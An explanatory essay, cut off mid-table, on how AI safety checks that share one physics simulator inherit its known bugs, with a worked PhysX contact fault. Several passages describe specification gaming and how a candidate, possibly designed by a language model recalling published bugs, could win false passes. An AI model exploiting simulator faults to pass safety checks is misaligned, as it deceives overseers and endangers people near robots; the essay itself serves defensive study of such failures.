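# When many AI safety checks share one simulator: known bugs, simulator diversity and cross-checking

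## How a safety check comes to depend on a simulator

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which a verifier must show, before an AI system acts, that the system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that ordinary testing can reveal examples of unsafe behaviour, but testers who find none can't tell how much they missed. They note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

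Their alternative has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that anyone can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model, even if the AI system itself remains a black box.

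A world model can be a set of equations, a probabilistic program or a trained neural network. For a robot or a car, the most readily available form is a simulator, the full program in which a scenario runs, including scenes, sensors and an engine. The engine computes what happens next. PhysX, MuJoCo and Bullet are engines, and two simulators with different names may use the same one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator has assumptions about its data and how far they generalise.

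Suppose a robot arm has to set a full mug on a table beside a seated person. A check might run like this:

1. A developer submits a candidate, here a controller that turns camera images into joint commands.
2. The checking organisation builds the scenario: the table, the mug with its mass and friction, the person, and a range of positions for the person's hand.
3. It writes the specification. The arm must never press on the person above some force, and the mug must still be standing on the table five seconds after release.
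4. The engine advances the scene in steps of about a millisecond. At each step it works out which bodies touch, what forces follow and where everything moves.
5. The verifier evaluates the specification on the result and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.

The complete procedure, from scenario to verdict, is called a pipeline. Everything the verdict implies about mugs and people comes from the simulator's engine. An organisation can carefully write its own scenarios and specification and still download the same engine as everyone else.

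### What the guarantee covers

Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification formally as a function ψ(π, m) of a policy π and a world model m, with a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. Because the function takes the world model as input and not the real world, the guarantee is conditional. If the world behaves as m allows, then π meets the specification to the stated degree. If the engine's value for the friction between mug and table is too high, that premise is false, and the mug can still end up in the person's lap even though the proof is valid.

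Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and propose several remedies. The model should represent its own uncertainty and, where feasible, overapproximate, meaning it allows a range of outcomes wide enough to contain the real one. For the mug, that could mean proving safety for every friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.6. They would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a trustworthy backup when observations depart from the model. In a footnote, they bound the effect of any remaining error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step over n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With millisecond steps, one second of motion is 1,000 steps, so the bound is about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

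These remedies work better for uncertain parameters than for software faults, because people can only set ranges for errors they have thought of. Widening the friction range does not fix an engine that registers contact between bodies that are not touching, as PhysX has done in a robot benchmark.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that the three-part scheme moves the problem without solving it, because somebody must now show that the world model matches reality closely enough. The talk suggests that the effort might be better spent on asking directly what could go wrong. Defenders answer that the model need not be exact, only sound, meaning that whatever really happens is among the outcomes it permits. To be useful, the model must also rule some outcomes out. Building such a model may be possible for electrical grids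 or simple machinery. The defence doesn't work for a stock physics engine, because an ordinary run returns a single future with no bounds around it. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a similar point about learned models, which often don't include operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints.

### Proof, simulation, and what is practical today

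"Verified in simulation" can describe two very different kinds of evidence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as exploring every possible execution of a discrete model, which ends in either confirmation or a counterexample. Falsification only looks for a counterexample, and not finding one gives much weaker assurance.

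Running the mug scenario many times gives the weaker kind of evidence. If 10,000 independent random runs produce no spill, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to scenarios drawn the same way and run in the same engine. It doesn't account for errors in the engine itself, no matter how many runs are added.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. Randomised tests are at Level 3 and automated search for failures is at Level 4, while strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. A pipeline that samples scenarios in MuJoCo is therefore a form of testing, however its results are certified.

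Such a pipeline could use proofs instead of simulation for small controllers. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that one main technique, computing every state a system could reach, is limited to neural controllers with hundreds of neurons, and that directly verifying motion planners with millions is intractable. The paper instead has a small, verified tracking controller follow the large planner's output. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that most methods for planning with learned dynamics lack formal guarantees, and that the certified ones typically depend on slow offline verification.

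Contact makes proof harder still, because forces jump when two bodies touch. In *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, Li and Chou (2026) plan with a smoothed version of contact, bound the difference between the smoothed and abrupt versions, and use that bound to compute a tube of states that the object provably cannot leave. The method handles planar pushing, two-armed manipulation of a bucket, and turning a cube inside a robot hand, a problem with 22 degrees of freedom.

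The abrupt version is itself a model, though. It assumes motion slow enough for velocities to be negligible, so it does not cover a mug that slips and falls. The theorem behind the bound also assumes that separate contacts do not influence one another. The test tasks do not meet that condition exactly, so Li and Chou rely on a numerical check that the bound still holds under a looser one. This is good engineering, but it combines a proof about a simplified world with an observation that the simplification seems tolerable.

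Driving presents a different obstacle to proof. The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for an autonomous car includes other road users, weather and human preferences, and some of its components are learned from data. Proofs can cover parts of such a system, but the practical way to check the whole system today is to run a simulator many times and count the failures. The same is true of most contact-rich manipulation.

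Some researchers use real data to correct the count from simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) argues that the gap between simulated and real performance rules out rigorous conclusions from simulation alone, even though the two correlate well in aggregate. Its method adds a small number of real trials. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap with a stated confidence.

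*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) goes furthest in separating the safety check from the simulator. Its test certifies a candidate using only data that an already safe policy collected in the real setting, so simulator errors, including engine bugs, increase the amount of data needed but don't weaken the safety guarantee. The method requires a safe policy already operating in the same setting, which the maker of a new product may not have.

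### False passes, false alarms and the effect of search

A safety check gives a false pass when it judges a candidate safe that would be unsafe in the world, and a false alarm when it judges a candidate unsafe that would be safe. The engine with too much friction produces a false pass for the mug. An engine that throws a correctly placed mug off the table produces a false alarm, and *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents failures of this type in robot benchmarks. Learned models also err in both directions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes prediction errors that make a safety filter either too conservative or overconfident in unsafe regions.

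A developer has every reason to investigate when a good controller fails, but none when a bad one passes, so a mistaken pass may stay hidden until someone gets hurt.

False passes are more worrying when someone searches for a high score, because the search favors candidates that benefit from engine errors. A candidate's simulated safety margin is its true margin plus an error. Even if the error averages zero over all candidates, it tends to be positive among the winners. Among 1,000 candidates with identical true margins and independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer's simulated margin will exceed its true margin by a little over three standard deviations of the error on average. A bug that greatly inflates the scores of a few odd motions makes this worse, because a thorough search will tend to find those motions.

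Wang and colleagues state as a general rule that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. High average accuracy does not prevent this. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case in which an arbitrarily small error in a model's predicted transitions reverses which action the model ranks best, and it advises comparing the prediction error with the advantage at stake. The footnote formula (1 − ε)ⁿ has the same weakness, because an ε measured on ordinary arm movements may be far too low for the movements that a search selects.

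This can happen without anyone cheating. Training a controller is a search for high scores, so a developer who trains in the same engine as the checker has optimised against the check before submitting anything. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the value of model-based evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures that swam, walked and jumped in simulated physics, and he warned that evolution would find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a later case from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to incorrect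 assumptions about the simulator's physics, which designers seldom make explicitly because the details never occur to them.

Neither case involved a safety check. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a newsletter essay on reinforcement learning, describes the gap between simulator and reality as reassuring, because it keeps some of the most exploitative behaviour from working on physical robots. For a safety check, that gap is a problem, because a robot can pass by exploiting the simulator and then behave differently beside a person.

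### One engine under many pipelines

Suppose twenty organisations check home robots, each with its own scenarios and specification, but all using the same engine. This is a simulator monoculture. If a bug in the engine makes a mug stick to the table's edge when it should topple, a candidate that leaves mugs on the edge can pass all twenty pipelines, provided their scenarios trigger the bug. A buyer would see twenty seemingly independent approvals, but they amount to only one check of whether the mug falls.

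Dalrymple and colleagues note in another context that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, the combined failure rate is at most 1/n². Safety checks that share a simulation engine don't meet this condition, because one bug in the engine can affect all of them. Wang and colleagues use the engineering term common-mode failure for a similar problem inside a single AI system, where the part that predicts and the part that evaluates share data and internal representations. In a simulator monoculture, separate organisations share the same engine and may not know it.

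Publishing a simulator bug can make it easier to exploit. Finding an engine error by search takes computing time and some luck, but a known bug, meaning a fault that someone has described in a public issue tracker, release note, paper or forum, may come with the steps to reproduce it. Anyone who wants a false pass can start from these descriptions, and so can an AI system that designs candidates and has read them. A careful checker can use the same descriptions to patch or avoid the faults, so keeping bugs secret is probably not the answer. This part of the argument is inference, because the exploits described above were found by search and not by reading an issue tracker.

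The 2024 paper does not discuss what happens when many users verify against one model. The closest it comes is an argument for the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the resources it requires to be spread over many AI systems, so that once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, checking each new system should take far fewer. That advantage is real, but it also gives every organisation a reason to reuse an existing world model, errors included. Their definition does allow a set of world models, or a distribution over them, in place of a single one, which leaves room for running a candidate in several engines. The later dispute with critics has been about whether a model can match the world at all, not how many pipelines rely on the same one.

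## Listing the engines that pipelines share and the bugs known in them

Product names usually don't show which engine a product uses, so two organisations can find out whether they rely on the same one only by comparing what each has installed. They first trace every pipeline to an engine version and its settings. They then collect the published faults in those engines and identify which faults could change a safety check's verdict.

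### From benchmark to engine

Inconsistent terms also make it harder to identify the engine a pipeline uses. Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues complain in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* that roboticists use "simulator" for an engine, for the software around it, or for a set of test tasks. They distinguish two levels above the engine. A simulation framework wraps an engine and adds robots, sensors and tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for success. A pipeline's report may name only the benchmark, so readers then have to find out which engine the benchmark runs on.

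The benchmark audit in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* gives enough detail to do this for four of them:

| Benchmark | Framework | Engine | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | robosuite 1.4.0 | MuJoCo 3.2.3 | 2 ms |
| RoboCasa | robosuite | MuJoCo 3.3.1 | 2 ms |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | SAPIEN 3.0.0b1 | PhysX 5.3.1 | 4 ms |
| RoboDojo | Isaac Sim 5.1.0 with Isaac Lab 0.54.3 | PhysX, on a graphics processor | 4 ms |

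ManiSkill, another manipulation benchmark, also runs on SAPIEN and therefore on PhysX. Udacity's self-driving simulator and the Donkey simulator, which hobbyists use with model cars, both run on the game engine Unity, whose standard 3D physics also uses PhysX. A checker would still have to find out which Unity release each simulator uses and which PhysX release that Unity release includes.

An inventory of engines can start with the list of installed packages, but that list may omit an engine bundled inside a simulator. SAPIEN ships PhysX inside its own library file, so the list shows a SAPIEN version but no PhysX version. SAPIEN 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 both contain PhysX 5.3.1, so upgrading from one to the other doesn't update the engine.

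The record should also include the engine's settings: the time step, the number of solver iterations, the distance at which the engine starts to generate contacts, and whether the physics runs on a CPU or a GPU. It should include the collision shapes too, because an engine usually replaces a mug as the artist drew it with a set of convex pieces that approximate it. In RoboTwin, the can consists of 22 such pieces and the basket of 54.

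Code between the benchmark and the engine can also change the physics. In RoboCasa, a kitchen fixture's code sets the position of its door between steps. robosuite 1.4 recomputes the dynamics before each step, which overwrites the starting guess that MuJoCo's solver would otherwise carry over. Two pipelines with the same MuJoCo version may therefore compute slightly different motion.

Replay is a good test of whether the trace is complete. An engineer records every motor command in one installation, rebuilds the scene in another and applies the same commands. If the engine, settings and surrounding code all match, the motion should match to the last digit. A mismatch means that something is still missing from the trace. The audit team got exact matches for all 25 RoboTwin episodes replayed on a different machine. On LIBERO, all 400 episodes matched when the team restored the solver's starting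 guess, and none of 33 matched when it didn't.

Engines can also be related without sharing code. MJX reimplements MuJoCo for graphics processors, and Brown and colleagues list the same contact-solving properties for both, though they rate MJX's accuracy lower. A flaw in the shared contact model will appear in both engines, but a coding error in one may not appear in the other, so it makes sense to list them separately and note the relationship.

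### How concentrated use is

The available evidence concerns research benchmarks. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, researchers compare current robot policies on simulated benchmarks built on two families of engines, MuJoCo and PhysX. The paper audits five benchmarks, of which three run on PhysX (RoboTwin, RoboDojo and RoboLab) and two on MuJoCo. A policy tested on all five would therefore be tested on only two engine families.

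Brown and colleagues find a similar pattern in their map of the field, where arrows run from each tool to the tools that depend on it and many start at the open-source engines. They also report that most recent papers on robot locomotion rely on Isaac Lab, which uses PhysX. Their adoption data end in 2024, so the current share may differ. They warn that popularity mainly reflects where it is easy to move a policy from simulation to a real robot, and that a popular tool is not necessarily realistic.

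The same survey compares nine engines, including Bullet, DART and Chrono, so teams have plenty of alternatives. They seem to use the same few engines because scenes and code already exist for them and colleagues already know how to use them.

The benchmark figures don't measure how companies check products before release, and some companies may have their own engine. But a company that hires people who learned on Isaac Lab and downloads scenes made for it has the same reasons to stay with PhysX as a university group does. Until somebody surveys actual safety checks, the figures are only a reasonable first guess.

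### Tracing a learned world model

A learned world model may contain no physics engine, so tracing its dependencies means identifying the base model, the data used to train and fine-tune it, and any simulator that produced part of that data. The simulator is easy to overlook because no package list will show it. A network trained on a million simulated grasps from one PhysX release can learn that release's contact errors as if they were correct physics, which makes the network dependent on PhysX.

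World models from different vendors are likely to share training data. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) describes interaction data with labelled actions, such as robot trajectories and vehicle fleet logs, as the scarcest input for these models. Such data can't be scraped from the web, and the brief warns of concentrated control. If only a few organisations own useful collections, several vendors may well train on the same one.

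Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that once people reuse a flawed environment, the error can spread to every system trained in it and every certification based on it. Its proposed remedy includes a time-stamped record that identifies the model and simulator versions. To show what pipelines share, that record should also name the base model's checkpoint and the origin of the fine-tuning data. If a vendor refuses to disclose that origin, the data should count as possibly shared, because treating it as independent would reward secrecy.

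Dan Ho, who co-authored the Stanford HAI brief, writes in its summary that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

### Collecting published bugs

A checker with a list of engines and versions can look for known faults, starting with issue trackers and release notes. For example, if the notes for release 5.4 list a fix for a contact error, that error is present in 5.3 and can affect anyone still using it. Comparing the source code of two releases can turn up fixes that the notes leave out.

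Researchers also search for engine faults by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for wrong behaviour. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) fuzzed four engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. All four compute motion and also gradients, which measure how the end of a simulation would change with each starting value. Developers use the gradients to train controllers.

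The hard part is to recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Xiao and colleagues rely on a property that any right answer must have. In a system that is deterministic, not chaotic and free of friction, two different starting states under the same forces can't lead to the same final state. Their test goes roughly like this:

1. Run a scene, for example a group of balls bouncing between walls, and record the final positions and velocities.
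2. Change the starting state slightly and run the scene again.
3. Use the engine's gradients to adjust the changed start until both runs end the same way.
4. If the endings agree but the starts are still clearly different, the simulated motion must be wrong. If the adjustment never brings the endings together, the gradients are wrong.

The team ran 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings, two scenes per engine. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (about 7%) triggered an error. One fault can affect hundreds of inputs, so this is not a count of distinct bugs. By publication, the team had traced seven bugs to a cause with help from the engines' developers. The team treats a few hundred of the flagged inputs as possible mistakes of its own because they showed no obvious error pattern.

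The individual bugs are more useful to a checker than the total. When several bodies collide at once in Nimble, the solver applies the push between each colliding pair twice, so velocities change by twice as much as they should. Brax checks for contact only at the end of each time step, although bodies can touch at any moment within it. Taichi's compiler produced wrong code for gradients while the motion itself stayed correct, and a caching fault in Warp sometimes set gradients to zero. A developer who trains a controller with those gradients would notice the Taichi and Warp bugs, but a check that only runs a scene forward would not detect them.

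For the mug on the table, a clean result from this kind of fuzzing is weak evidence that an engine handles grasping correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested neither MuJoCo nor PhysX. They also had to exclude friction, which keeps a mug in a gripper, because with friction two balls that start at different speeds can come to rest in the same place. The test also can't catch an engine that is wrong in a consistent way. If gravity were half its proper strength, different starts would still lead to different endings.

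Bug reports from robot projects cover a wider range of faults. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, collected 6,813 issues and pull requests and 17,127 code changes from 80 projects, and ended up with 885 confirmed bugs. Of these, 230 concern simulation:

| Type of simulation bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong physical features | 168 |
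| Conflicts and collisions between agents | 42 |
| Inconsistent interaction with objects | 12 |
| Errors in the simulated environment | 8 |

These bugs come from the projects' own repositories, so many will be faults in how a project uses its engine, not in the engine itself. Liao and colleagues also classified the causes. For the 168 bugs with physical features, their figures add up to 147 caused by ordinary programming errors, such as a wrongly assigned value, a missing access check or a misused library function, and 21 with causes peculiar to AI-controlled robots. Someone who searches a tracker for "physics bug" will probably miss many relevant reports, because a report may mention only a variable.

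The collection has a bias that matters for safety checks. Liao and colleagues kept a bug only if it had a harmful symptom and they could reproduce it or see it in a video or image. Among the symptoms of all 885 bugs, crashes appear 170 times and results that contradict physical reality appear 40 times. Trackers are likely to understate the bugs that cause mistaken passes, because such passes tend to go unnoticed.

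Forums and video sites are a weaker source. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 clips of physics failures in games, 429 of them from YouTube and 54 from Reddit. Gravity violations, such as a police car hovering above a street, make up 40%. A clip shows the symptom but normally not the engine release or the settings. A checker can use it as a lead, but should list the bug only after reproducing it.

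For each bug, Liao and colleagues stored the affected version, material showing how to reproduce it, and the patch if one existed. This is a sensible format to copy, though confirming the bugs took them about six person-months.

### Deciding which bugs matter

Most listed bugs won't affect a given pipeline. For each bug, the checker has to establish whether the installed version contains it, whether the task can trigger it, and whether it would push the verdict toward safe or unsafe.

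An engine's version number is a first indication of whether a pipeline has a known bug, but running the bug's published reproduction in the pipeline's own build is safer, because the framework's developers may have patched the engine or changed a setting. If no reproduction exists, the entry should be "unknown".

Whether a task can trigger a bug depends on the task's objects and movements. For example, a fault in simultaneous collisions is irrelevant to an arm that touches one object at a time. An engineer can use logs to count how often the triggering condition occurs in ordinary runs, but a count of zero covers only the candidates tried so far. A developer's search may find a movement that no earlier candidate made, so the list needs separate entries for "not seen yet" and "impossible in this scene".

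The direction of the error depends on the specification as much as on the bug. RoboLab, which runs on Isaac Sim, has a fault that makes objects stick to a gripper after it opens. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* applied an automatic rule that flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In 10 of the 20 clips that the team inspected by eye, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. In one case, a drill hangs from a single finger past the edge of the table.

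A bug list can't be sorted without the specification, because the same bug can cause errors in opposite directions. Suppose a drill stays stuck to the robot's hand in the simulator after the hand opens. If the specification says that the robot must put the drill down, the episode counts as a failure, which may be a false alarm. If it says that nothing may fall off the table, the candidate passes even though a real drill would drop on somebody's foot, and only this second error can hurt anyone.

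Some reachable bugs are harmless. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes, an object begins partly inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep, and MuJoCo pushes it out at up to 1.83 m/s. The objects come to rest before the robot acts. The policy in the audit succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes with such a start and in 94.8% of the others, so the fault had no visible effect on the score. It would matter under a specification that limits how fast any object may move near a person, because the scene could violate the limit before the robot acts.

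Engines also don't always give a warning when a scene is invalid. Xiao and colleagues saw Brax simulate a robot arm whose palm was clearly below the ground, with no warning.

### Four pipelines and five bugs

In this example, four invented organisations check whether a robot can put a mug into a thin-walled basket without dropping it. The software and the bugs are real.

- A uses RoboTwin's scenes, with SAPIEN 3.0.0b1 and a 4 ms time step.
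- B has built its own scenes in SAPIEN 3.0.3, with a 10 ms step.
- C uses LIBERO's scenes, with MuJoCo 3.2.3 and a 2 ms step.
- D uses RoboCasa's scenes, with MuJoCo 3.3.1 and a 2 ms step.

| Pipeline | False contact at thin walls | Object sticks to open gripper | Object starts inside its support | Contact tested once per step | Double push in simultaneous collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | Unknown, same engine family | No report | Above about 5 m/s | Absent |
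| B | Present | Unknown, same engine family | Depends on its scenes | Above about 2 m/s | Absent |
| C | Absent | No report | Present | Thin, fast parts | Absent |
| D | Absent | No report | No report | Thin, fast parts | Absent |
| Likely error | Either | False pass | Usually none | False pass | None here |

Each column shows which pipelines share a bug. The false contact, a PhysX 5.3.1 fault that throws correctly placed objects out of their containers, affects both A and B, even though they use different scenes and SAPIEN releases and might seem independent. If both reject the same candidate because the mug flew out of the basket, their agreement adds very little evidence against the candidate.

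The sticking gripper deserves attention first, although the table has no confirmed case of it. It can produce a false pass, it occurred in another simulator that uses PhysX, and the audit team hasn't repaired it. A and B should each test for it by opening the gripper in mid-air a few hundred times and checking whether the mug always falls.

The entries about contact testing are based on the pipelines' settings. A developer quoted by Xiao and colleagues calls the problem found in Brax "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators", so SAPIEN and MuJoCo may have it too. SAPIEN begins to generate contacts when two bodies are within 20 mm of each other. With A's 4 ms step, a body has to move at 5 m/s to cross that margin between two tests. With B's 10 ms step, 2 m/s is enough, and a mug reaches that speed after falling 20 cm. An ordinary drop therefore exposes B to the problem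 but not A, even though they use the same engine. MuJoCo's pipelines test every 2 ms, but a mug falling at 4 m/s still moves 8 mm in that time, which is more than the thickness of many thin walls. This is the only column that covers both engine families, and such overlap limits what a second engine can add.

Nimble's double-push bug affects none of the four pipelines, so it can come off the list. It would have to go back on if one of them adopted Nimble as a second simulator for cross-checking.

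The table contains no bug that C and D share and the others lack. This absence reflects which five bugs were chosen and is not evidence that C and D are independent, since both run MuJoCo. Unpublished bugs will reach pipelines through the same shared dependencies as published ones, so the dependency trace is a better guide to shared exposure than the bug list, which mainly shows where to start testing.

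### Why a known bug stays in use

It may seem odd that anyone would run a safety check on software with a published fault. There are ordinary reasons for it.

Developers pin each component to an exact release because an upgrade can break the program. Xiao and colleagues had to test an older version of Nimble, 0.8.32, because a new fault in the later release kept crashing their runs. When a framework bundles its engine, as SAPIEN does, users can't easily upgrade the engine alone, even if they know about a fix.

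Benchmarks are valuable because they let people compare new results with old ones, and even a tiny repair to the engine can make that comparison invalid. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* changed a single constant in SAPIEN's copy of PhysX and replayed recorded actions from four episodes. The replays diverged from the recordings during the grasp, thousands of steps before the fault had occurred, because the constant also affects ordinary contacts. Anyone who repairs the engine therefore has to rerun all the earlier policies or accept two incompatible sets of scores. A regulator who has approved products under the old engine would face the same choice, with more at stake.

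Other faults are approximations chosen for speed. Testing for contact only once per step saves compute, which matters when a robot trains in thousands of parallel scenes. Brown and colleagues write that MuJoCo and Bullet offer high accuracy on CPUs but limited speed and parallelism, while engines that run on GPUs allow much faster training. A little inaccuracy may be acceptable in training. A safety check runs far fewer scenes and could use smaller steps, yet it often reuses the training settings because the files already exist.

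Vendors may also leave it to users to deal with a fault. NVIDIA's PhysX documentation has a section called "Overlapping objects explode", which recommends limiting how fast the engine separates overlapping bodies, but users have to read the page and choose the limit themselves.

Finally, tracing bugs takes skilled labour. Xiao and colleagues traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two of them by the time of publication. These reasons are all sensible, and together they suggest that a checker should expect known bugs in a working pipeline and plan for them.

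### Whether language models know these bugs

A language model that designs candidates has trained on large amounts of public text, very likely including issue trackers and research papers, so it has plausibly learned about some engine bugs. But neither the fuzzing study nor the benchmark audit tests whether a model can recall a fault in a particular PhysX release and would design a movement that relies on it.

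The nearest evidence is on whether models can recognize physics failures. Li and colleagues showed several detection systems 1,000 game clips, half of them with a physics failure. The system that best told faulty clips from normal ones used prompts for Google's Gemini model and was right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the team's own prompts, Gemini reached up to 89.5% accuracy at naming the kind of violation. The models tested are from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so current ones may do considerably better. But exploiting an engine takes more than the common sense about physics needed to notice that a car shouldn't hover, because it requires knowing which inputs make the car hover.

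An experiment could settle much of this by using two copies of an engine that differ in one known bug. The audit team has already built such a pair for SAPIEN. A language model writes controllers for the same task with no information about the engine, with its name and version, or with the full bug report. Researchers then run every controller in both copies and measure how much more often controllers pass in the faulty one. If that gap widens when the model learns only the name and version, the model is probably recalling the bug from training. If it widens only with the full report, the danger comes from what the model can look up while it works.

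A fault that helps the candidate, such as the sticking gripper, would give a clearer answer than the false contact in SAPIEN, which mostly makes good placements fail. But the experiment would first need a repaired copy of the engine with the gripper fault to compare against.

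## A worked case: a PhysX fault in a robot benchmark

The false contact in PhysX 5.3.1 is an unusually well-documented engine bug. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* traces it from failed benchmark episodes to one constant in the engine's code, then changes the constant and reruns the benchmark. The benchmark, RoboTwin, measures task completion rather than safety, but its procedure resembles a safety check in that the system being tested acts in a scene, the engine computes what happens, and a script evaluates the result.

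In the task Place Can Basket, a robot has to put a can into a basket. In one test episode, LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, puts the can inside the basket and lets go. Within a single physics step of 4 ms, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, about 80 km/h, while no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. The jump is over before the next camera frame, so the video shows the can flying out but not what caused it.

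The team calls this a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity explains. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 episodes contain one. Most come from five tasks with thin-walled containers, where 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures have an artifact. In the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures do. RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, which is given the exact position of every object, loses cans in the same way, so poor control by the policy is not enough to explain the losses.

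### From a small triangle to a flying can

PhysX has to work out the distance between each nearby pair of convex pieces, one from the can and one from the basket. It uses GJK, a standard algorithm that Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi published in 1988. Subtracting every point of one piece from every point of the other gives a shape that contains the origin if the pieces overlap. Otherwise, the shape's distance from the origin equals the gap between the pieces. GJK finds this distance without building the whole shape. It keeps up to four of the shape's corners, finds the part of the figure they form that is closest to the origin, looks for a corner that gets closer still, and repeats until the distance stops shrinking.

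Sometimes three corners a, b and c lie almost on a line. The direction perpendicular to such a triangle is numerically unreliable, so PhysX falls back to a line segment. It calls a triangle degenerate when

|ab × ac|² ≤ ε

The length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area. In PhysX 5.3.1, with lengths in metres, ε is 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the usual measure of rounding error for single-precision numbers. This has little effect on triangles a metre across, but the left side shrinks with the fourth power of the triangle's size. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX treats it as degenerate even though its corners are far from lying on a line. The walls of RoboTwin's basket are made of pieces about this small.

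In the episode with the can, the rest follows in a few steps:

1. A piece of the can and a piece of the basket wall are 21 mm apart, just beyond the 20 mm at which SAPIEN, RoboTwin's simulation framework, starts to generate contacts.
2. GJK reaches a triangle below the threshold, falls back to a segment and stops making progress.
3. It leaves through an exit meant for degenerate cases. This exit returns two points that are not the closest ones, and it skips the check on whether the pieces are near enough to matter.
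4. The contact routine looks up the faces on which those points lie. One point is inside its piece or on the far side, so the routine selects a face that points away from the other piece.
5. Measured from that face, the gap plus the thickness of the piece counts as penetration. PhysX reports an overlap of 27.5 mm between two objects that are not touching.
6. The solver, which computes the contact forces, removes the whole overlap in one step and throws the can out.

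Across the 99 artifacts on this task, the median reported overlap is 21.5 mm. Separating two bodies by that distance in 4 ms takes a speed of 5.4 m/s, which roughly matches the can's velocity change of 4.36 m/s.

PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶, the square of the old constant. With that value, a right triangle with two equal short sides counts as degenerate only if those sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm.

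The warning about exploding objects in NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* applies to objects that actually overlap. An engineer who followed it would look for badly placed objects, but this basket had none.

### How the team found the constant

The team's tool, SimuGuard, wraps the function that advances the physics. It records the motor commands before each step, then records the position and velocity of every body and the depth of every contact afterwards. All 59 tracked objects moved identically with recording on and off.

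A detector then picks out episodes for a person to examine. It flags an object that suddenly gains speed just after a contact, unless a fall from the object's height or something the robot is pushing would explain the speed. Five robotics engineers, who did not know where the clips came from, judged 37 of 40 flagged events on the can task physically implausible. They judged none of 20 comparison clips implausible.

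The recordings had already ruled out the ordinary explanation. One step before an artifact, the can and the basket wall are apart. At the next step, PhysX treats them as deeply overlapping, although the can has moved less than a millimetre.

To experiment on an episode, the team first had to reproduce it exactly, so SimuGuard always replays from the first step. Restarting from a state saved just before the artifact would be quicker, but NVIDIA's *PhysX Limitations* warns that such a replay can be nondeterministic when bodies are in contact. In SAPIEN, these restarts drifted by millimetres to centimetres. The team replayed 96 failed RoboTwin episodes (2.42 million steps in total) from the first step, and all of them matched the originals to the last digit.

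Reproducing the robot's motion was not always enough to reproduce the verdict. RoboTwin's success checks also use how far the robot was told to open its gripper, a value stored outside the physics simulation. When the team left that value out, only 7 of 12 replays of a bowl-stacking task returned the recorded verdict, but all 12 did when it was included. Tests of a safety-check replay should therefore compare verdicts as well as trajectories.

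The next step was to rerun episodes with one parameter changed. Changing a parameter from the start told the team little, because small differences during the grasp also rescued failures that had no artifact. So they switched the change on 0.1 seconds before the first artifact and left everything earlier identical to the recording. The can task had 21 failures with an artifact:

| Change | Failures that now pass | Median peak speed of the can* |
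|---|---|---|
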